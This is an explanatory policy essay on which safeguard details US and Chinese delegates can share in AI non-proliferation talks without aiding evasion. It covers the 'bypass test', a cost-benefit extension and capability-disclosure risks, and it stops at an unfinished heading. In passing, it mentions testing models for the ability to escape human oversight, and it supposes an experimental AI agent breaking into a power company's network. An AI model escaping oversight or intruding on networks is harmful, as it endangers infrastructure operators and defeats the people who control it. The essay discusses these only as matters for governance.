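# What Can Be Shared in AI Non-Proliferation Talks Without Helping Anyone Evade the Controls

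## AI non-proliferation and the talks about it

AI non-proliferation is the effort to keep dangerous AI systems, and the knowledge used to build them, from spreading to more actors. The term comes from nuclear policy, where it covers the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections and trade controls that developed around it. There is no such treaty for AI, only a loose collection of laws and company practices. In 2026, the United States and China resumed official talks on the subject after a two-year gap.

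Officials who want to cooperate on a protective measure have to describe it to each other, and some descriptions would help a listener evade it. How much they can safely share depends on what they are protecting, who is listening and what each side wants from the talks.

### What could spread

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that encode what an AI model can do. A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars producing them, but they are stored in computer files that cost almost nothing to copy, and nobody can recall a copy. Whoever copies the files has the model, though running a large one still takes a good deal of hardware. Some developers publish their weights, and those models can no longer be contained.

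Know-how is the practical knowledge of building such systems, including how to prepare the data, how to keep a long training run stable, and which promising ideas turn out to waste money. It spreads through research papers, conversations and people changing jobs. An actor with enough of it can build a model instead of stealing one.

Advanced chips are the easiest of these to control because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make them. But customers can use chips without owning them, because data centres rent out computing power over the internet. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent time, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

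### The main measures

Publication norms are shared expectations about which AI research results to publish, delay or withhold. OpenAI gave an early example in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months and published the largest version last.

Structured access means letting people use a model for certain tasks without giving them its weights or code. Users send requests over the internet, the model runs on the developer's machines, and the developer can refuse a request or close an account.

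Export controls are laws that require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. The best-known AI controls cover chips. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, according to AsiaOne.

Chip sellers, cloud computing companies and AI developers use customer checks to find out who a customer is and what they want the product for. Banks run similar checks before they open an account.

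Weight security means protecting the weight files from theft by outsiders or staff. It includes encryption, limits on who may handle the files, and monitoring of the machines that hold them.

These measures depend on one another. A chip export rule achieves little if sellers do not check their customers, and structured access no longer serves its purpose once somebody has copied the weights. Governments write export controls, but companies carry out most of the other measures, so a diplomat who describes American or Chinese safeguards is often describing what private firms do. Bessent said in May 2026 that the US government was consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their most capable models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

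### Tracks 1, 1.5 and 2

Diplomats sort talks between rivals into numbered tracks. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments. Track 2 talks are unofficial talks between private experts, such as academics, retired officials and company researchers, who speak only for themselves. Track 1.5 talks are unofficial talks that some officials attend. China and the United States held the third round of a Track 1.5 dialogue in the summer of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026).

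Only track 1 talks can bind a government. Their delegates may also know secrets, so they have more to reveal by accident. Informal track 2 talks can still reveal harmful information, because a company engineer may know nothing about intelligence work but understand the company's defences better than any diplomat.

Unofficial talks can continue when governments stop talking, but they do not replace official contact. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a revival of the official (track 1) dialogue on AI. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* cites his appeal as one of several signs that China's policy community was open to talks.

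### Two aims under one word

"Non-proliferation" can mean keeping dangerous AI from third countries and from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminal gangs, or keeping it from the other party to the talks. Two rivals may both want to keep it from outsiders, but they cannot work together on keeping it from each other.

The two countries' common interest is clearest for non-state actors. When their presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model had just exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software, and banks were hurrying to repair their systems. Lawder reports that government officials feared criminal or terrorist groups would use the model to disrupt markets and the global financial system. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had written that month that the most pressing AI risks cross borders, giving the spread of attack capabilities to non-state actors as an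 example.

Third countries are a harder case because both powers want customers and influence abroad. In May, Bessent spoke of putting American best practices and values on AI models and then rolling them out to the world. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued the same month that AI governance must include the Global South and not become a closed club of a few technological powers. A Chinese delegation that shared her view would find it awkward to list countries to keep out. Any agreement on third countries would probably have to be narrow, perhaps covering a few states that both governments regard as reckless.

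Neither government hides the rivalry. Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China, and said he did not think there would be any talks if China were ahead. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, cites both President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan that calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

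The same measure often serves both aims. Good security for model weights works against both criminal gangs and foreign intelligence services, and a customer check can turn away a front company run by terrorists or by a rival state. A delegate therefore cannot discuss the measures aimed at outsiders while keeping those aimed at the rival confidential.

### The official dialogue, 2024 to 2026

The first official US-China talks on AI risk took place in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", a statement Lonergan quotes from the American record. After the Geneva meeting, formal discussion of AI risks stopped for two years.

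Dialogue resumed with Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, without giving its scope. Bessent described the scope as "halting proliferation", by which he meant keeping the most capable models out of the hands of non-state actors. He told CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices for this purpose. The non-proliferation label therefore comes mainly from the American account. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* notes that Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had spoken before the summit of a "race to the top" on safety, which suggests a wider agenda.

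Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The consultations also covered tariff cuts. Before Xi's state visit to Washington that week, Bessent also met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, where US officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

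The presidents took up the proposal. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists the same two items but calls the technology "super intelligence," or SI, the administration's preferred name. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that neither the threshold for using the channel nor the content of a notification was clear. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in the working groups it created.

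Lonergan observes that these arrangements are not arms control because they have no enforcement or verification mechanism. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. On this reading, the arrangements consist almost entirely of disclosure.

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest official description of what the delegates would disclose, in an address to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss keeping human judgment in command. He also warned that "our interests will not always coincide". Both remarks appear in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In May,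 Bessent had announced a different aim, non-proliferation, which concerns who can obtain a model rather than what tests show it can do.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, and accounts of what they settled differ somewhat. According to the Chinese readout, reported for Xinhua by 杨 and 王 (2026) in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, while Trump proposed more cooperation on super intelligence, farm products and energy. Trump also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Afterwards he told NBC News that the leaders thought at least minimal guardrails were a good thing. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions,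 according to a Reuters report cited in B.T.'s *Trump* (2026).

Bessent gave a firmer version the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The Chinese readout has only the general phrase about human control. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two sides still disagreed on chips and export controls.

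It is unclear whether the working session due in November took place. The Chinese readout from Shenzhen does not mention it. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the dialogue should cover next, still gave November as the planned date. Neither government appears to have published an account of what delegates told each other. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

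### Partner and target

The target of a measure, meaning the actor it is intended to stop, may be the other party in the US-China talks. The Commerce Department's new chip restrictions came six days after Bessent's speech about exchanging best practices and three days before the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne reported that Bessent, returning from Shenzhen, described the American lead in AI as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. China also restricts exports of some AI technologies, and since 2020 its restrictions have covered certain methods of personalised recommendation.

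Suppose an American official explains to a Chinese counterpart how cloud companies screen their customers, so that Chinese companies can turn away the same criminal groups. This may well help stop the criminals, but the Chinese government would also learn how the American screening works, and that screening has to catch Chinese companies too. A Chinese official who described how a Beijing laboratory guards its model weights would face the same problem, since American intelligence agencies would presumably want that information.

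Silence also has a drawback, because the Chinese companies in this example cannot adopt a check that nobody has explained to them. Delegates therefore need a way to decide what to describe for each measure. One proposal is the bypass test, in which they consider whether detailed knowledge of a measure makes it easier to evade.

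## Does knowing a measure in detail make it easier to bypass?

In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) proposed the bypass test as advice for unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts. Both worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They published their brief in early May 2024, the month of the Geneva talks.

Guest and Williams looked for topics that experts from rival countries could discuss usefully without causing either of two harms. One was proliferation, since a conversation about safety can pass on knowledge of how to build more capable systems. The other was unintended capabilities disclosure, which means revealing how advanced a government's AI is against its wishes. They picked out lower-risk topics in each of seven areas of discussion, from company safety practices to methods for testing models. The bypass test belongs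 to the area they call non-proliferation measures.

### The test and its limits

Guest and Williams write that discussions of non-proliferation measures should exclude unpublished technical details of AI systems and information that someone could use to evade the measures, so that the risk of proliferation stays low. Participants sharing best practices should therefore choose only measures for which "detailed knowledge of the measure does not make the measure easier to bypass". Otherwise, talks meant to keep dangerous AI from third countries might help the United States or China get around measures already in place.

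They illustrate the test with three measures:

- **Publication norms.** Experts could discuss how to balance the value of sharing research against the danger of spreading harmful capabilities. Guest and Williams think it unlikely that this would help anyone evade the norms.
- **Structured access.** In a footnote, they say experts could probably discuss best practices for this too without weakening it.
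- **Weight security.** Detailed information about how developers protect model weights "might be an example" of something too risky to share, because listeners could use it to get round the defences.

All three judgements are tentative, and Guest and Williams support them with a sentence or two of reasoning rather than evidence from past talks.

They also leave out espionage, such as the chance that a participant who travels to a meeting becomes an easier target for spies, because they consider only what people say about agenda items. They do not discuss how much benefit would justify a given risk. They set aside US export controls on China because they were unsure whether putting those controls on the agenda would be productive. Their non-proliferation topics concern third countries, whereas in 2026 the American government described its aim mainly in terms of non-state actors. Their reasoning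 still applies, because in both cases two rivals are trying to keep something from an outsider.

### The argument behind the test

Guest and Williams do not set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but it has four steps:

1. A partner in keeping AI from third countries is also the target of other measures.
2. What participants hear can reach organisations linked to them.
3. For some measures, knowing the details helps the target get past.
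4. Participants should therefore leave those details out.

There is plenty of evidence that the partner in these talks is also a target of controls. Guest and Williams cite American controls on chipmaking equipment, which apply to China and many other countries, and American efforts to stop foreign states from stealing model weights. They also cite China's export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. These policies have outlasted changes of government. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trace American chip controls from Trump's first term through four expansions under Biden. They saw signs that the second Trump administration would simplify the controls rather than abolish them. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts in November 2026 still counted new American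 curbs on AI chips among the threats to the two countries' détente.

But some measures target countries other than the negotiating partner. Suppose the United States runs special checks on buyers from one small state that neither power trusts. The checks would not apply to China, so the danger in explaining them to Chinese delegates would be that somebody passed the details on to the small state. Nuclear policy gives some reason to worry about this. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, yet Guest and Williams note American complaints about Chinese nuclear exports to Pakistan.

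It is also plausible that information travels, because dialogues are held largely to pass it on. Guest and Williams hope that discussing AI risks will leave both the participants and their institutions better able to respond. An expert who goes home and explains a useful safeguard to a Chinese AI company can also explain the safeguard's weak points. Governments listen for weak points too. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials argued in July 2026 that renewed talks would serve American security by giving Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing presumably hopes to learn similar things about the United States.

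Guest and Williams write that linked organisations "could" use the details, but they give no documented example of anyone evading an AI measure with information from a dialogue. The risk probably depends a lot on who is listening, since a diplomat may forget a technical remark that a security engineer would write down.

Their examples also show why details matter more for some measures than for others. A publication norm keeps a result out of print, and a reader who knows the norm still does not have the result. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that if the leading groups neither publish nor leak their methods, outsiders can learn only what the open-source community knows, which may be several months behind the frontier. Reading the leading groups' publication policy would not close that gap. Likewise, a customer who knows that the weights stay on the developer's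 machines still cannot copy them. But a full description of how a developer guards its weights could help someone steal them, because it may reveal where the protection is weak.

These points alone do not show that participants should leave such details out. The risk of helping a target is a reason to withhold a detail, but sharing it might still do more good than harm. Guest and Williams avoid this problem by writing for readers who already treat preventing proliferation as a priority. A government more worried about a terrorist attack than about a slight gain for its rival could accept everything they say about targets, leaks and details and still decide to share.

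### Objections and replies

Guest and Williams never define "detailed". A delegate could describe weight security in one sentence or in a hundred pages, and the test sets no limit on length. They do warn against sharing "exploitable details" of defences, which suggests that a detail matters if somebody trying to get past the measure would act differently after hearing it. Telling a rival which faults a company has not yet repaired would change a thief's plans, but telling the rival that the company encrypts its weights would not, because any competent thief would already assume it.

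Whether a measure passes the test can also depend on the level of detail. Guest and Williams mostly sort whole measures, treating publication norms as safe and weight security as risky. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, found that rivals could discuss a good deal about weight security. They agree that each organisation must keep its specific protections confidential, but they see room for joint research on encryption methods suited to very large files, and for common specifications for the tamper-resistant devices that would help protect models. Countries have already agreed on international standards for cryptography while keeping their own implementations secure. Bucknall and colleagues add that partners must share only high-level protocols and standards, and that the work must not expose vulnerabilities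 in existing systems.

Publication norms can fail in the same way. A laboratory reveals little by saying that it withholds research on certain dangerous capabilities. If it listed the withheld papers and explained why each one mattered, a rival's researchers would know which ideas to try and might soon rediscover the results. Delegates would therefore do better to apply the test to each statement they plan to make than to each measure.

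Another objection is that the test, taken literally, would count against discussing published export rules, since knowing them helps a smuggler plan. Governments publish these rules so that sellers can obey them, but smugglers can read them too, so a delegate who reads one aloud tells nobody anything new. Guest and Williams seem to accept this. They call several non-proliferation topics low-risk because participants can discuss them without using non-public information, and they say that discussing published safety research would presumably have little additional effect. The risk therefore depends on how much a disclosure adds to what the listener could already find out. Even discussing public material may add something, because published descriptions go out of date and an official who confirms one saves the listener the work of checking it.

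Finally, discussing a topic may be worthwhile even if a little sensitive information passes between rivals. Guest and Williams expect discussions of their lower-risk topics to reduce proliferation overall, because a reduction in proliferation to third countries would outweigh any slight increase between the United States and China. They give no figures for either effect. Their claim also covers only topics they had already judged fairly safe, so it does not justify delegates explaining how a company guards its weights.

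Whether they are right depends partly on what China wants. Guest and Williams describe its position as unclear. The Chinese government has expressed concern about criminals and terrorists misusing AI, and it has joined the main nuclear non-proliferation regimes. But it also promotes a Global AI Governance Initiative that calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI. If China did little to keep AI from third countries, the talks would leak a little information and achieve little else. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is more hopeful. It argues that rival powers have already united to keep nuclear material from terrorists and could find similar common ground on AI.

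The damage from a leak also depends on who gains from it. China has the engineers, money and data centres to exploit a stolen model, which many third countries lack. A small increase in what reaches China could therefore do more damage than a larger increase in what reaches several weaker states.

### Later work

Later writers have rarely discussed the test directly, perhaps because it takes up so little of the brief. A web summary, IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs*, recommends sharing best practices on "some" non-proliferation measures without explaining how to choose them. Bucknall and colleagues cite the brief, but only for its suggestion that countries compare their experience of regulating AI.

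Their own method still suits the subject better than a yes-or-no answer. They grade four areas of cooperation against four risks, including the exposure of sensitive information, on a scale from minimal to moderate. Writing shared protocols is graded "minimal" for exposure because protocols usually standardize widely known practices, though they warn that the risk depends on how specific the protocols are. Shared infrastructure is graded "moderate" because building it may require a country to describe its existing systems. These grades cover sensitive information in general, not only information that helps someone bypass a measure. The agreement between the two works on weight security is also not fully independent, because Guest and Williams thank Saad Siddiqui, a lead author of the later paper, for his input.

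*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists how countries can mutually implement and enforce non-proliferation measures as an open question. It also recommends early agreements to avoid secrecy, since countries may otherwise be unable to trust each other not to run hidden AI projects. Keeping quiet about a safeguard is different from hiding a project, but a rival may find it hard to tell a well-guarded laboratory from a hidden one. Refusing to discuss security can therefore create distrust, which the bypass test doesn't take into account.

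### Comparing the added risk with the benefit

A sharper test would weigh the harm that a disclosure adds against the good it does. The version below is an original extension of the bypass test, and neither Guest and Williams nor the later authors propose it. A delegate would share a piece of information if

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H* < *B*

Here *p*₀ is the chance that the target gets past the measure if the delegate says nothing, and *p*₁ is the chance if the delegate explains it. *H* is the harm a successful bypass would do, and *B* is the benefit of explaining the measure, in the same units as *H*. Only the difference between *p*₁ and *p*₀ matters, so repeating information the target already has does not add to the risk.

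The benefit comes mainly from what the partner does with the information. It can be estimated by multiplying the chance that the partner adopts the measure, how much the measure would then reduce the risk from outsiders, and the harm those outsiders could do.

The American official in the earlier example wants Chinese cloud companies to copy American customer checks and turn away a criminal group, without helping the Chinese state's front companies pass the same checks. The official could give a general description of what customers must prove about themselves, or a detailed one that also includes the settings that decide which accounts get a closer look. All the numbers in the table are invented, and the chances are for one year.

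| | General description | Detailed description |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a front company passes the American checks, if the official says nothing | 10% | 10% |
| The same chance after the description | 10.5% | 18% |
| Harm if a front company passes | 200 units | 200 units |
| **Added expected harm** | **1 unit** | **16 units** |
| Chance that Chinese companies adopt the checks | 50% | 50% |
| Reduction in the criminals' chance of getting computing power in China, if they do | 4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
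| Harm if the criminals succeed | 300 units | 300 units |
| **Expected benefit** | **6 units** | **7.5 units** |

The official should share the general description, which does 5 units more good than harm, but withhold the settings. Sharing the settings too would add 15 units of harm and only 1.5 units of benefit, since Chinese companies can choose their own settings once they understand the idea. A strict reading of the bypass test would rule out even the general description, because sharing it makes the American checks slightly easier to pass.

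The result depends on whether the partner acts on what it hears. If the chance of adoption fell below about 8 per cent, the general description would no longer be worth giving. This matters in the US-China case because, as Lonergan observes, the arrangements agreed in 2026 include no means of verification, so American officials might never learn whether Chinese companies had adopted the checks. The detailed description would be a mistake even if adoption were certain, because it would produce 15 units of benefit and 16 of harm.

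The two governments would also fill in the table differently. Washington counts it as a harm when a Chinese front company gets American computing power, while Beijing may count it as a gain. But they do not have to agree on the values, because each decides only what its own delegates say.

The comparison is weak because nobody knows the real numbers, and the people best placed to estimate them may be biased. Security staff who would take the blame for a breach may overrate the danger of talking, and diplomats who want an agreement may underrate it. Very uncertain estimates are a reason for caution, because a delegate who withholds a detail can still share it at the next meeting, but a disclosure can't be taken back.

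The original bypass test is still useful as a first filter, since it needs no numbers. Delegates can share a statement if it would not change what a competent evader does and reveals nothing else sensitive. They need to estimate risks and benefits only for the remaining statements.

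## Risks of sharing that the test does not catch

A statement that helps nobody evade a control can still do damage. It might help a rival build a better model, or reveal how good the speaker's own models have become. Guest and Williams wrote the bypass test only for evasion and deal with these other dangers separately.

### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues divide the risks of joint safety research into four:

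- It may advance AI capabilities everywhere, because work meant to make models safer sometimes makes them more capable too.
- It may advance a rival's capabilities in particular, which worries whichever country is ahead.
- It may expose other sensitive information. Researchers who want to estimate what AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for example, need to know that infrastructure in depth.
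- It may give a partner openings to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in jointly written software.

Evasion is not listed as a separate risk. It falls mostly under sensitive information, when that information describes a safeguard. A partner could also defeat a control by hiding a backdoor in a jointly built inspection device, but no rule about what delegates may say would prevent that.

Bucknall and colleagues then rate four kinds of joint work. Verification research develops ways to check claims about an AI system, such as a claim about how much computing power was used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

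| | Advances capabilities everywhere | Advances a rival's capabilities | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

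Protocols come out lowest because they mostly record common knowledge, though states and companies sometimes steer international standards towards their own interests.

Verification research does well on the test because it confirms a claim about a model without improving the model, and the partners can agree beforehand which facts to check. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over each other's territory only with sensors of an agreed resolution. But an inspector who enters a data centre to count chips may also see its security systems, and a partner could plant a flaw in the verification system and use it to fake compliance. Developing the system openly and paying outsiders to find faults would make such a flaw harder to hide.

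Infrastructure is riskier to share because it has many uses. Computers bought for safety research can also train dangerous models, although partners on a shared system are more likely to notice if one of them tries to do so.

Evaluations can reveal how to make a model more capable, because testers try to get the best performance they can from it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, which made the phrase as useful to product developers as to testers. A good test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure their progress. Tests for weapons knowledge also draw on expertise that governments keep secret.

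Bucknall and colleagues based their ratings on their own judgement, not on records of past leaks. They say that rivals need not avoid the riskier areas. They did not rate the benefits, so a low risk rating does not mean a topic is worth discussing.

Bessent expects the official talks to cover evaluations. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked 13 people with experience of official or unofficial dialogues to rate twelve possible topics. They rated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats near the top for feasibility and value combined. The group was small and came largely from Kimmel's contacts, but its preference is a concern because discussing tests in these fields would expose the most sensitive knowledge.

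Guest and Williams suggest partly avoiding this by sharing methods of testing whether a model can escape human oversight, but not methods of testing whether it can help with weapons. A rival would struggle to turn an uncontrollable model against anyone in particular, whereas techniques for drawing out a model's weapons skills are directly useful to an attacker. They admit that tests of a model's ability to act on its own could still help developers build better AI agents.

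### What a safeguard implies about a model

According to Guest and Williams, unintended capabilities disclosure can happen in two ways. A participant may deliberately reveal a capability to build trust, even though the government concerned would object, or listeners may infer a capability from a conversation about something else.

The main example is red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. If participants learn that a developer has started red teaming for a particular danger, they may take this as evidence that its models could plausibly pose that danger. A sudden increase in a developer's precautions can give the same impression.

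How much a listener learns depends on how surprising the news is. Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a developer's new model can carry out serious cyberattacks. It also thinks the developer would start testing for this with 90 per cent probability if the model had the ability, and with 30 per cent probability if it did not. These numbers are invented, but with them the news that testing has begun raises the rival's estimate to

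(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

If the developer tested every model for cyberattacks, the two probabilities would be equal and the estimate would stay at 20 per cent. A delegate can therefore talk more freely about precautions a developer takes with all its models than about ones it has just introduced.

The news about red teaming passes the bypass test, since knowing that a model is red-teamed does not help anyone steal it or get past its safeguards. Sharing the news may still do harm. Guest and Williams warn that a rival who learns a country's strengths and weaknesses can invest in countermeasures to the strengths, compete in some other field, or attack where the country is weak. Uncertainty about an opponent's abilities also deters governments, so one that learns what its opponent can do may act more boldly.

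It is unclear whether disclosure would speed up a race to build more powerful AI. In one formal model, more disclosure makes a race more dangerous, but in a later one it does so only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Listeners can also draw the wrong conclusion from a disclosure, and may then race against a capability that doesn't exist.

Delegates should expect their counterparts to look for such clues, which are part of why the former officials in Chow's report favour talks.

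Anthropic faced this problem publicly when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections against theft and misuse. Its report *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explained that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed them. This weakened the inference that it did. But Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the protections, so a careful reader could still guess that Opus 4 was closer to needing them.

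Mythos's cyber capabilities were public knowledge. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in March that Fortune had obtained an unpublished Anthropic blog post describing the model as far ahead of all others in cyber capabilities. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which brought together large technology companies to secure important software, and said it did not plan to make Mythos generally available. A Chinese commentator translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* remarked that the company had told the world what the model could do but refused to let the model do it.

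Anthropic made that announcement deliberately, but the reaction shows how a rival can respond to such news. According to OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment*, the founder of 360, a Chinese security company, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and argued that China could not let the United States be the only country with such a capability.

### Safety methods that improve performance

Some safety methods also make a model more useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model on these choices to predict which answers people will like, then adjusts the first model to produce answers to which the second gives high scores.

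The method that can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests can also teach it to follow instructions, which is most of what customers pay for. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times larger that lacked this training. An engineer who explains how to collect better feedback is therefore giving advice on both safety and product quality.

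*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, adds that feedback training can instil whatever values the trainer chooses, including Communist Party ideology. It also describes two less direct ways safety work can raise capability. A developer could use a test of hacking skill to train a model to hack. Research into how models work internally, which scientists pursue largely for safety, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These are especially valuable to Chinese developers, who have trouble buying advanced chips.

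Some safety research avoids this drawback. Guest and Williams recommend sharing work on how AI systems interact with each other, on discouraging them from seeking power, and on detecting unusual behaviour, because none of it is likely to make a single model much more capable. But discussing how a method applies to an unreleased model could still reveal something about that model.

RAND also argues that sharing safety methods can be dangerous even if they add no capability, because they may encourage the other side to use AI more. A Chinese military that trusted its AI more might put it in more weapons, where a system that was somewhat safer but still unreliable could start a crisis. American officials had a similar worry about giving Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons. The total risk rises if use grows faster than safety improves. For example, a method that halves the chance of an accident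 per mission but triples the number of missions would increase accidents by 50 percent. RAND gives no evidence that AI safety methods have had this effect, and a country under competitive pressure might deploy its systems whether or not they were safe.

RAND argues that keeping these methods secret could matter even if it preserves a lead of only a few months, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster. It accepts that there is some truth in the objection that secrecy only delays China's researchers, who will discover most of the methods anyway.

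Events since then suggest that leads are short. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that models with published weights are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. In June 2026, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working as an agent, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The US government was still debating how Anthropic's newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, should be released to the public, so China may have caught up only with what American companies were already selling.

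A short lead can still be useful. Just Security observed that restricting access to Mythos "only buys time", but also that defenders can use the same model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. If a safety method leaks, a country therefore loses what it could have done with the months of lead time. That loss would be small if several laboratories were about to publish the method, and larger if the method protected software that had not yet been repaired.

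### The case for non-technical topics

RAND concludes that Americans would be safer discussing non-technical matters with China. It suggests discussing risk management procedures, "red lines" that mark when a model's behaviour calls for greater concern, incident reporting, and the experience of running a national safety institute. RAND thinks the United States could also learn from China, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

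This advice fits the ratings by Bucknall and colleagues, who also favour protocols. It protects technical secrets well, but RAND concedes that non-technical cooperation can also encourage bolder use. The advice does less to stop participants from accidentally revealing their capabilities. Guest and Williams note that if some participants keep saying regulators should prioritise AI-designed biological weapons, others may conclude, without hearing any technical details, that those participants' models have improved in that area.

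Incident reports can also reveal what a government's AI can do, even if they give away no method. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren, September 2026) proposed a standing forum to agree on definitions, share information, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Agreeing on the form of a notice reveals much less than sending one. If one government used these procedures to report that an experimental agent had broken into a power company's network, the other would learn what the sender's agents can do.

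### Three harmful statements

A delegate could do a different kind of harm with each of these invented statements:

- "Our cloud companies look closely at a customer only when its monthly bill passes this figure." The risk is evasion, because a front company that knew the figure could avoid attention. This statement fails the bypass test.
- "Last month we began testing our new model for help with biological weapons." The risk is unintended capabilities disclosure. The statement does not make the tests or the model's safeguards any easier to get past, but a rival may conclude that the model has become dangerous.
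- "Our model became much better at following instructions once we asked the people rating its answers to explain their choices." The risk is advancing a rival's capabilities. The statement describes no control that anyone could bypass, but a rival's engineers could try the technique on their own models the next day.

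## Why some measures still work when everyone knows them

Some safeguards that delegates describe to a rival will still work afterwards, as a good lock does when a burglar knows how it was built. Others will be much less useful, like a hidden safe once the burglar knows where it is. Cryptographers have studied this difference since the nineteenth century, and later writers have examined how far their conclusions apply to other defences.

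### Kerckhoffs's principle

Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the cipher must not require secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands" (translation from *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*).

A cipher has a method, which stays the same for every message, and a key, a short secret that the sender and receiver share. An army may need to teach the method to hundreds of clerks, so sooner or later the enemy will capture a manual or bribe somebody. If the cipher depends on a secret method, the army must then design a new one and retrain everyone, but if only the key has to be secret, it can choose a new key the same afternoon. A modern cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and knowing the method does not tell the enemy which one to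 try.

Kerckhoffs wanted designers to assume that the enemy already knew their army's methods, but he did not ask armies to publish them. A government can follow his advice without telling a rival anything.

Most non-proliferation measures have no key, meaning a secret that can be changed if it leaks. Structured access works without one because customers who know how the measure works still don't have the model's weights. Other measures depend on keeping a fact secret, such as the monthly bill above which a cloud company looks closely at a customer. The company could change this figure as an army changes its cipher key, but it would be a poor key because only a few figures are plausible, and a front company could find the right one by gradually spending more until somebody asked questions.

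### Swire's model

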